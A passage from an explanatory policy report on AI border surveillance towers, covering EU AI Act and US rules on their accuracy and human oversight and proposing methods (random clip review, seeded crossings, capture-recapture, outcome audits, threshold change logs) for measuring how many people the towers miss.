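The check would not find misses in any case, because the two reviewers examine only the matches the system reports. A match stands only if both confirm it. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches and their errors are independent, about 90 percent of correct matches remain (0.95²). The second reviewer protects people from wrongful identification but also rejects a few more correct matches.

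### Which border systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. In migration and border control, these include lie detectors, risk assessments of individuals and tools for examining asylum or visa applications. They also include systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, except those that check travel documents.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of high-risk systems, including a surveillance tower that flags people so that border guards can respond and a maritime system that cues guards to intercept a boat. Neither has to identify anyone to count as high-risk. The Act exempts some preparatory software, such as a program that only removes noise from video. A filter that separates people from cattle would not be exempt, because it has to detect people.

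Software that finds people in distress at sea solely to coordinate rescues is not high-risk, but the same software becomes high-risk if it also alerts a border patrol, because the Act focuses on a system's intended purpose. Oddly, this means that a system meant only to save lives is exempt from the duties on accuracy and oversight, even though a person it misses could die.

These examples are the European Commission's reading of the law. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

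The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization uses it, according to the text of Article 2(3) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An army's system for detecting an invasion is exempt. If the army also uses it to stop migrants, the word "exclusively" means the exemption should no longer cover that use, even though the operators are soldiers.

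Governments could still describe ordinary border control as national security. The legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that a future court ruling might narrow the exclusion. Until then, the same kind of tower could fall under the Act in one country but not in another, depending on how each government describes its purpose.

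### When the duties begin

Border agencies do not have to meet any of these duties yet. The duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the systems in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026.

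Systems already in service by December 2027 generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. This grace period applies to a whole type and model. If one tower was lawfully in use by December 2027, an agency could install more of the same design in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

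Adjusting the alert threshold quadrupled the misses in the example with 100,000 events, but an agency might argue that this adjustment is not a significant change to the design.

### Following a miss through the Act

Suppose that in 2031, with all the duties in force, a European tower labels nine people as cattle and raises no alert. Four further duties might help someone discover the mistake.

**Accuracy.** Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and the provider to state in the instructions its accuracy and the measures used. The article does not set a minimum detection rate or require the provider to report the system's detection rate. The stated accuracy could therefore be misleading, since a system that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate on the events in the opening table. The Commission must encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, which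 could help if they separate misses from false alarms.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks or monitor performance. Mislabeling a person as an animal seems to fit that description. But the article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and even there it requires input data only from searches that produced a match. A border system's provider could log every discarded detection, or mainly alerts and technical faults, and claim either way to have recorded what was relevant.

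Article 26 requires border agencies that deploy a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. CBP typically keeps tower footage for 30 days, so the longer period would help when someone finds a body after two months. The logs need not contain pictures, though, and an entry such as "animal, 3:12 a.m." is of limited use without the image.

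The agency must also monitor the system according to its instructions, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A malfunction that indirectly leads to a death can count as a serious incident. But the duty to report begins when the agency has identified the incident, and the article does not require it to check whether a tower missed someone who died nearby. Law enforcement agencies can withhold sensitive operational data from these reports.

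**Monitoring by the provider.** Under Article 72, the company must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. It "may" get this data from deployers or other sources. The duty again excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement, which could easily include records of where and when a tower detects people. The company would then know how the tower performed in its own tests but not at the border.

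The mistake in 2031 could therefore remain hidden without anyone clearly breaking the law. The company depends on the agency for data, and the agency follows the company's instructions on what to monitor. If those instructions don't cover data that triggered no alert, the agency can carry out its routine checks without ever opening the images of the nine people.

The same arrangement could also close the gap, because Article 14 allows a provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions included regular checks of data that triggered no alert, the agency using the system would have to carry out the checks. An agency could demand such instructions when it buys a system. By September 2, 2027, the Commission is also due to publish guidance on monitoring by providers, which could recommend measuring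 missed detections.

### The US requirement for autonomy

Section 90004 of the US *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) provided $6.168 billion for border technology and related purposes. CBP may not use this money to buy or deploy towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has tested them and accepted that they deliver "autonomous" capabilities. To qualify, a tower must use AI or similar software to detect people and objects "accurately," identify what they are and track their movement. The system must also be able to make operational adjustments without active engagement by staff or continuous human control.

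An operational adjustment could be as simple as turning a camera to follow someone. The definition allows CBP to keep having an agent make the final decision about an alert, but doesn't require it to.

The law sets no numerical threshold for "accurately". CBP runs the test and decides whether the tower has passed, so the law allows it to accept a tower with a poor detection rate. The condition also doesn't cover towers on the maritime border, although the same section funds technology there and GAO reports that CBP wants its new towers for coastal and maritime areas.

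Congress has since extended the policy. Biometric Update reports that Section 207 of the 2026 DHS funding law bars CBP from using one of its procurement accounts for surveillance systems that are not autonomous. In June 2026, the *Secure America Act* provided another $3.45 billion for border technology and repeated the 2025 condition on towers word for word.

Fortune (2026) reports that supporters of autonomous towers want agents in the field instead of in front of screens, while experts have warned about bias and other problems. Moving agents away from the screens also leaves fewer people to notice a crossing that the software missed.

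The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025) reports that only Anduril's towers met the condition when the law passed. Relying on one supplier makes neighboring towers more likely to share the same software errors.

### When a US agency has to provide human oversight

The rules on oversight come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

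Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact and monitor their performance. They must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using a system, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

The classification of a border tower depends heavily on the phrase "principal basis." CBP could argue that an alert only prompts an agent to look at a picture, and that the agent's judgment is the basis for sending anyone out. That is a fair argument about alerts. But when there is no alert, nobody makes a judgment, and the missing alert may be the only reason no one goes to help. A classification based only on alerts would leave out the decisions in which the software has the most influence.

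Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that DHS gave some uses in an earlier inventory a lower classification, as not affecting rights, because a human reviewed the output. The article objects that the output could still feed into an investigation and that people tend to defer to automated systems.

The 2025 inventory uses three labels, according to the independent site DHS AI Explorer: "high-impact," "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" and "not high-impact." The chief AI officer reviews each use and gives a justification. A tower's label determines whether CBP has to meet OMB's minimum practices for that tower.

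DHS can also change a system's classification later. FedScoop reports that after publishing the inventory in January 2026, the department lowered the classification of a CBP identity app for travelers from "high-impact" to "presumed high-impact but determined not." CBP gave no justification and deleted the risk management sections it had already filled in. The app isn't used to detect people in the desert, but the change shows how little outsiders may learn about a system's oversight once an agency decides that the strictest rules don't apply.

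Even the high-impact label would not guarantee that anyone looks for missed detections. Testing and monitoring could include a detection rate, and should for a surveillance tower. An appeal can help a resident whom agents stopped because of a false alarm, but it doesn't help with missed detections because they involve no decision to appeal.

### Does requiring a human check help?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that such policies can do harm. He argues that they give people a task that the available evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Having a human present then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the operator when something goes wrong.

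The DHS inventory fits this argument well, because the department used the presence of a reviewer as a reason to apply weaker safeguards and did not have to show that the reviewer caught errors. The EU Act is harder to criticize on these grounds, since it combines human oversight with duties on accuracy, logging and monitoring. But those duties are weakest for missed detections, which are also the errors a human overseer can do least about.

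People can catch some of these systems' errors, so Green's claim that people cannot supervise them is too broad if it covers every kind of error. In Huegli's 2020 experiment, airport screeners found far more complete bombs than the two weaker alarm systems did alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) offers a way to distinguish which tasks people can do. It treats the system's error as a signal that the overseer has to detect. As in baggage screening, success then depends on the overseer's sensitivity and decision criterion (the paper calls the criterion "response bias").

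This helps explain why a warning about automation bias may help less than expected. A warning can make operators more willing to reject an output without making them better at recognizing a wrong one. They would then reject more false alarms but also more real alerts. A sharper picture, better training or more time can improve sensitivity, which allows operators to reduce both kinds of error.

An operator who receives an alert has a picture to judge, so sensitivity may be high. But if the console shows nothing about discarded events, the operator's sensitivity to misses is zero. Making the operator more suspicious does not help much, because only about one silent event in 20,000 in the opening table is a miss, and patrols sent to check these events at random would almost never find one.

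Langer and colleagues apply the same framework to unfair outputs, which can be identified only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. This matters to border residents because an operator who judges one alert at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the system flags people in one village far more often than people in another. Finding that pattern requires reviewing many alerts.

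The case for a human check on alerts is still strong. Suppose an operator looks at the 1,094 alerts in the opening table and rejects 95 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the real alerts. Agents then go out about 140 times instead of 1,094, which saves a great deal of work and spares many ranchers and other residents an unnecessary stop. An operator may also recognize that someone needs a doctor.

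However, the operator's errors also increase the number of relevant people or vehicles that get no response, from the 5 in 100 that the system missed to almost 10. An operator who sees only alerts can reduce false alarms but can't reduce the number the system missed. That operator therefore can't prevent both kinds of harm, even if a law relies on them to do so.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then submit both to public review. He does not conclude that agencies should let the software decide alone. A border agency could gather much of the evidence on false alarms from its existing alert records. For evidence on misses, it would have to give its operators something to review other than alerts, and measure how many of the missed people they found.

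## Proposals for reviewing alerts and checking what raised none

A border agency needs a better way to present alerts and a separate routine for finding missed detections. Psychologists have tested several alert displays on students. US agencies have tried some of the routines for finding misses, mostly at official crossing points rather than on the land between them.

### Grading alerts by how likely they are to be real

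A plain alarm gives the same signal whether a detection is almost certainly a person or is doubtful. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues proposed an alarm with several levels, now called a likelihood alarm, whose color or wording shows how likely the alarm is to be real.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared a plain alarm with two graded ones. Forty-four master's students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an automated system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Each of the three alarm systems flagged 68 containers, and all were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a flagged container and could not inspect it.

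| Alarm | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts acted on | Unnecessary repairs | Flagged faults ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 43% | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Red and yellow | Red 88%, yellow 29% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Red, amber and yellow | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

(The last two columns are estimates. They follow from the others if students could not tell real alerts from false ones of the same color.)

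Grading the alerts significantly reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults. When the system gave yellow warnings as well as red alarms, students acted on every red alarm and ignored most of the yellow warnings, which included about half of the faults the system had flagged. This was sensible because the experiment penalized a missed fault and an unnecessary repair equally. Ignoring most yellow alerts would be a much worse strategy for border operators, since a person they miss may die.

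It is not clear how many levels work best. In *The more the better?*, students made more correct decisions with four or five levels (counting "no alarm" as a level) than with three, and the paper recommends four. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a third level in their cockpit experiment.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, found that a stricter plain alarm led to fewer misses by the person and the system together than any other alarm they tested, even though the alarm itself missed more. This was probably because people ignored fewer of its alerts. The benefit would not carry over to a control room where operators already open nearly every alert, because a stricter threshold would make the software miss more and there would be few operator errors left to prevent.

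Graded alerts work best if the operator can check them. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave some participants access to the raw data behind each alert. Those with access made better decisions about alerts. Checking the data hurt their performance on a second task when they had a plain alarm, but not when they had a graded one. A border console should therefore put the footage one click away from every yellow alert and list unopened alerts for someone else to review.

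### Showing disagreement, doubt and outages

Sensor fusion usually reduces the evidence from several sensors to one score, so the operator cannot see whether their results conflicted. In the forest-border system, a thermal camera could detect a person with complete certainty and no alert would be raised because the other sensors had detected nothing. An operator could judge this case better if the screen showed that the infrared detectors had detected nothing and that trees blocked the color camera's view.

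*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes software that could supply this information. It estimates what each sensor can currently see and compares what the sensor should have reported with what it did report. The software doesn't mark down a sensor for reporting nothing when its view is blocked, but a sensor that repeatedly contradicts the others has less influence on the combined result. In simulated city traffic, the software was nearly 90 percent accurate at identifying sensors that an attacker had taken over. Nobody appears to have tested it at a border, where weather or plants are likely to be the usual cause of disagreement between sensors.

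When a track (a series of linked detections) appears unreliable, the software either flags it for investigation or removes it. For border surveillance, flagging is much safer. When one camera detects a person and three other sensors do not, the camera is often wrong, but sometimes it is the only sensor with a clear view. Deleting its track would then turn a correct detection into a miss. A flagged track takes an operator a few seconds to check, and it stays in the record if the operator has no time to look.

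More information does not always improve decisions, however. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw an AI system's prediction, and then an explanation of it. They knew the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but after seeing its predictions they were right only 49.8 percent of the time. The explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. An agency that adds sensor readings and confidence scores to its alerts should test whether operators make fewer errors, not just ask whether they like the display.

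The console could mark an area as unwatched when its tower fails, and as poorly watched when fog reduces detection. These notices hardly need an experiment to justify them, but one could help decide how prominent they should be, since people can get used to a warning light as easily as to an alarm.

### Limiting alerts to the time available

When there are too many alerts, operators can review each one briefly or review fewer carefully. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models this choice for an operator reviewing evidence from a drone. In the model, evidence builds up as the operator looks, and the chance of a correct decision rises along an S-shaped curve. An operator who expects to find nothing needs some time before the evidence outweighs that expectation.

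Suppose an operator thinks that one alert in ten is real. With one group of settings for the model, the operator recognizes a real person 4.5 percent of the time after looking for one second and 46 percent after four seconds. Looking at two alerts for four seconds each would then find about two and a half times as many people as looking at eight alerts for one second each.

Srivastava and colleagues propose software that suggests how long to spend on each item, given its importance, its difficulty and the length of the queue, but they did not test it on working operators. The agency would have to decide what happens to the other six alerts. Withholding them would in effect raise the alert threshold at the busiest time, when more people may be crossing. The alerts should stay visible as "not reviewed," so that a colleague can take them or a supervisor can see that the shift needs help.

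Operators also need a rule for closing doubtful alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, suggest one for cybersecurity that depends on the costs of the two errors. The analyst should pass an alert on for investigation if the probability that it is real is at least

*t* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

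If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *t* is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The method greatly reduced the weighted total of errors in a simulation with recorded network traffic, but the study only proposes a trial with human analysts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that passes on any alert the software is very uncertain about, even if its probability is below the threshold. They define "very uncertain" as a probability between 45 and 55 percent. With a threshold of 9 percent, all of those alerts would go forward anyway, so the rule has no effect. A border agency that wants such a rule would have to apply it to alerts just below its own threshold.

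### Random review of unalerted clips

None of these displays helps operators find people who raised no alert. The most direct way to look for them is to review a random sample of the data that raised no alert.

In the two-sensor example, the system that weighed both sensors' evidence missed about 5 people a day among some 9,900 events without an alert, so about one unalerted clip in 1,980 contains a person. Watching every clip for 30 seconds would take more than 82 hours for each day of recordings. The chance of finding at least one person in a random sample of *n* clips is

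1 − (1 − 1/1,980)^*n*,

which reaches 95 percent at about 5,900 clips, or 49 hours of viewing.

The agency should spread those clips over many days, for example by reviewing 100 a day for two months. If most misses happen on a few foggy nights, a sample from one clear day could contain none. The agency should also allow for reviewers' errors. If reviewers find only 70 percent of the people in planted clips, they would need about 8,500 clips and 71 hours for the same 95 percent chance. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets help even without feedback, but they recommend telling searchers immediately when they overlook one.

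Finding one missed person proves that the system misses people, but gives little indication of how often. A sample of 5,900 clips would contain three missed people on average. If reviewers found three, the true number of misses could plausibly be from 1 to 15 a day, and the detection rate from 75 to 98 percent. Reviewers would have to find about 100 missed people to narrow the detection rate to between 88 and 92 percent, which would take 1,650 hours.

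Checking unalerted clips takes far less work if reviewers sample more heavily near the threshold. Under the normal model from the two-sensor example, the 400 or so clips a day that score just below the threshold make up 4 percent of the unalerted clips but contain about three-quarters of the missed people.

| Unalerted clips | Clips per day | Share containing a person | Viewing time for a 95% chance of finding one |
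|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,900 | 1 in 1,980 | 49 hours |
| Just below the threshold | 400 | 1 in 110 | Under 3 hours |
| The rest | 9,500 | 1 in 8,000 | About 200 hours |

Staff could watch every clip just below the threshold in under three and a half hours a day. If they watched the clips live, they could also send help, and the clips would in effect become a yellow alert.

The remaining clips also need checking, because the software may mistake a group of people for cattle and give them a very low score. Reviewing only clips near the threshold would miss that error. A reasonable plan might cover 100 of the 400 near-threshold clips a day and 50 of the other 9,500. To estimate the total, the agency would count each person found in the near-threshold clips as 4 and each person found in the rest as 190, because a clip's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. A single find among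 the low-scoring clips would change the estimate a lot, so the agency would need months of data before relying on it.

Random review cannot find a person whom no sensor registered, because there is no clip of that person to sample. Where cameras record continuously, reviewers could also sample random stretches of video, but they would still miss anyone the camera was not pointing at.

### What happened when US agencies inspected at random

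The US Customs Service began a similar program, COMPEX, at official crossing points in 1995. Inspectors normally chose travelers for a thorough search because something seemed suspicious. COMPEX added random searches of about 12,000 travelers a year at each large port. Customs could estimate how many violations its inspectors were missing by comparing the two sets of searches.

GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reports that in fiscal year 2000, targeted searches at land ports were 12.6 times as effective as random ones. Customs nonetheless estimated that it caught only 15.3 percent of serious violations there. Anyone who had looked only at the targeted searches would have concluded that inspectors were very good at spotting violations.

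GAO warned that these figures might be unreliable because inspectors did not always follow the rules for random selection. One inspector watched two lines of passengers and always picked from the same one. Others looked only briefly at vehicles that the program required them to search thoroughly. In the immigration service's own version of the program, no port completed all of its scheduled inspections in 1999, and completion rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent. A border agency could avoid some of these problems by having a computer choose the clips and log every one that the reviewer skips.

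CBP, which took over this work, still has a random examination program at its ports, but the program will not operate in fiscal year 2026. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) adds that officials do not know when it will resume, and that its sample was already too small to estimate unlawful entries through the ports. Random review is easy to cut because it mainly reveals shortcomings in the agency's own work.

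### Seeded crossings

A seeded test starts with a person whose presence the testers already know about, so it can expose a failure at any point from the sensor to the dispatcher. Statisticians who count animals call this "plant-capture," according to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*, which also describes its use at borders under the name "red teaming."

If the system detects all of 60 test crossings, its miss rate is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The reason is that a system with a miss rate of 5 percent would detect all 60 only

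0.95^60 ≈ 4.6 percent

of the time. One miss in 60 raises the upper limit to about 8 percent.

The result applies only to crossings like those in the test. Suppose a tower misses 2 percent of people in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. If no tests take place in fog, the tower has a 30 percent chance of detecting every test walker. Setting a separate 5 percent limit on the miss rate for clear days, clear nights, fog and rain would take 240 crossings. The test walkers should also vary as real people do. Tests for rescue should include people who sit or lie down, as someone with heatstroke might.

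CBP already has a unit for covert tests, the Operational Field Testing Division, but it has run far fewer tests. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* counts 213 at land ports between fiscal years 2013 and 2018, covering forged documents, hidden contraband, radiation and other threats. The division never analyzed 135 of them together with other tests, and officials said that in some cases there were too few to analyze. Only seven tests involved radiation, for example, and even if inspectors had passed all seven, their true failure rate could have been as high as 35 percent.

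Test crossings take staff time and can be dangerous in the desert. They can also draw agents away from someone in real trouble, so a coordinator who knows about the test must be able to call it off. Feeding recorded sensor data into the system, much as airports insert images of threats into X-ray screening, is cheaper and allows many more cases, but it does not test the sensors.

### Comparing the towers with an independent source

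A second source of information can show how many people the towers missed, even though neither source finds everyone. The method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. Suppose towers find 80 people in a certain area and week, patrols find 50, and 40 people are on both lists. Towers therefore found 40 of the 50 people whom patrols found, or 80 percent. If that share holds for everyone, the total is

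80 × 50 / 40 = 100 people,

and the towers missed 20, including 10 whom the patrols missed as well.

Because the patrols' list has only 50 people, chance alone makes the detection rate uncertain, with a range of about 67 to 89 percent. The method's assumptions matter more than chance. The sources have to be independent, meaning that a person found by patrols is no more or less likely than anyone else to be found by towers. Border patrols rarely meet this condition because agents often respond to tower alerts. If 150 people had crossed, the towers' true detection rate would be 53 percent. But if alerts had led patrols to many of the people the towers detected, the lists could be the same as in the example, and the estimate would still be 80 percent.

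Some people are also easier for every source to detect. Suppose 50 people are easy to spot and 50 are hard, and each source finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each source then finds 50 people, with 41 on both lists. The estimated total is 61 people instead of 100, and the estimated detection rate is 82 percent instead of 50 percent. Statisticians can partly correct for this by adding a third source, or by making separate estimates for day and night or for groups and individuals.

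Errors in matching usually have the opposite effect, lowering the estimated detection rate. If the agency fails to recognize 10 of the 40 shared cases, because footprints and a camera image do not obviously belong to the same person, the estimate falls from 80 to 60 percent.

CBP came close to making such a comparison in late 2012, when it flew a military radar over part of Arizona. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar shows U.S. border security gaps* (2013) reports that the radar helped agents detain 1,874 people in three and a half months and spotted 1,962 others who got away. Agents therefore caught 49 percent of the people counted, compared with the 64 percent that GAO had estimated for the wider sector in 2011.

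A CBP spokesman objected that the comparison left out people whom agents detained after the radar had flown on, which would make 49 percent too low. But the radar was guiding the agents, so they probably caught more people than they would have without it. The figure also measures arrests, not alerts. To estimate the towers' detection rate, CBP would have had to keep the radar's findings from the agents and then check which of the people the radar detected had also caused a tower alert.

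Existing statistics on people who got away cannot replace this work. Axios' *Trump's border blind spot* (2026) reports about 70,000 for fiscal year 2025, but this figure covers only people whom agents saw or whose traces they found. DHS also estimates undetected entries with a statistical model from 2016, which officials told GAO no longer reflects current conditions. CBP is piloting a newer simulator that uses the number, location and capabilities of its sensors. GAO considers this realistic data a strength but notes that nobody can fully validate an estimate of unobserved people. If CBP overstates what its sensors can do, the simulator will presumably understate the number of people they miss. Seeded crossings would provide measured detection rates for the simulator.

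### Tracing known cases back through the logs

An outcome audit starts with someone known to have crossed the border, such as a person who died, someone a rescue team found, or someone agents arrested farther inland. The auditor works out which towers the person passed and when, then looks for where the process failed.

CBP already does something similar at official crossings. When other police forces arrest someone, field office staff may check whether the person recently came through a land port. If so, GAO reports, they review the inspection record and video to see whether officers followed procedures, and use what they learn to advise officers. CBP could do the same for towers, reviewing data that raised no alert instead of the inspection video.

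An audit of the deaths near US towers depends on preserving the recordings before the usual 30-day retention period ends. The auditor can then check the outage records, the data that raised no alert and the alert logs, in that order.

Auditing deaths can reveal the causes of missed detections, although deaths cannot give a detection rate. If ten audits all found the same software error, that would justify a repair, even if the error were rare overall. Arrests that began without a tower alert are more numerous than deaths, and matching them with the tower logs would also provide the second list for a capture-recapture estimate.

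Guards and agents will cooperate with audits only if the purpose goes beyond finding someone to punish. A former official told the Los Angeles Times that rank-and-file agents feared looking bad when the airborne radar began counting people who got away. An agency could promise not to discipline staff for honest errors found in audits, provided the promise excludes falsified records.

### Cost, privacy and who should do the checking

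No single check covers every kind of missed detection, and the checks differ considerably in the burden they place on staff and on people who live near the border.

| Check | Main cost | Misses it cannot find | Effect on privacy | Best run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Hours of viewing for each find | People no sensor registered | Staff watch residents who set off no alert | Reviewers who do not work in the control room |
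| Seeded crossings | Dozens of crossings for each set of conditions | Failures in conditions nobody tested | Small, since the walkers agree to it | A testing unit independent of the tower program and the vendor |
| Independent source | A second search, plus matching | People whom both sources tend to miss | Can add a new form of surveillance | Statisticians with no stake in the towers |
| Outcome audit | Detailed work on each case | People who never come to anyone's attention | Reveals personal details of the dead and rescued | An inspector general or another outside body |

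Random review raises the most difficult privacy problem, because nearly all the clips show animals, ranchers and residents. But the amount of footage can be small. A sample of 5,900 clips is 49 hours of video, while one camera records 8,760 hours a year. The agency could mask houses, delete each clip once reviewers have scored it and auditors have checked their work, and let everything outside the sample expire on schedule. It should also bar staff from using the clips for unrelated investigations.

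That last rule also matters for any second source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that CBP used its airborne radar at least 30 times for other agencies in 2012. An agency that buys a sensor to check its towers can easily end up using it to watch people too. Footprints, calls from residents and existing patrol records are less complete, but using them requires no new cameras.

An agency with little money could start by auditing outcomes and reviewing clips that scored just below the alert threshold, since it already has the data for both. Neither would give it a detection rate, which would require the broader random sample or the seeded crossings. It should publish that rate at least as a range, without locations that would help someone avoid the towers.

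### Who may change the threshold

These checks are of limited use if someone can change the threshold between measurements without leaving a record. In the two-sensor example, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 100 to 50 a day would also raise misses from about 5 to 7.5. That is one more missed person for every 20 false alarms avoided, so a named official who is responsible for rescues as well as arrests should approve the change.

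Operators know best when false alarms have become unmanageable, so they should be able to request a change to the alert threshold. They may also need to mute one faulty sensor for an hour, with a notice on the screen and the mute ending automatically. They should not be able to lower the system's sensitivity permanently, and the vendor should not be able to do so through a software update. An update can change the scores, and therefore the number of missed detections, even if the threshold stays the same.

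Zhou and Liao propose thresholds that adjust themselves. Their system would use an operator's brain activity to infer how well that person was recognizing hazards, and would lower the alert threshold when recognition was poor. They recorded brain activity from 70 construction workers who judged pictures of building sites, but did not test the system on the job. At a border, a struggling operator would receive more alerts, which might make the problem worse. The detection rate would also vary with who was on duty, and an auditor could not interpret a night with few or no alerts without a record of the threshold at every moment.

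The record of each change should contain the old and new settings, the software version, the date, the reason, and the names of those who requested and approved it. Before approving a change, the agency should run both settings on the same stored clips, including clips of people the system is known to have missed, and record how many alerts and misses each produces. Every exclusion, such as a rule to ignore a certain pasture, should expire after a few months unless someone renews it, so that exclusions do not pile up as they did in cybersecurity.
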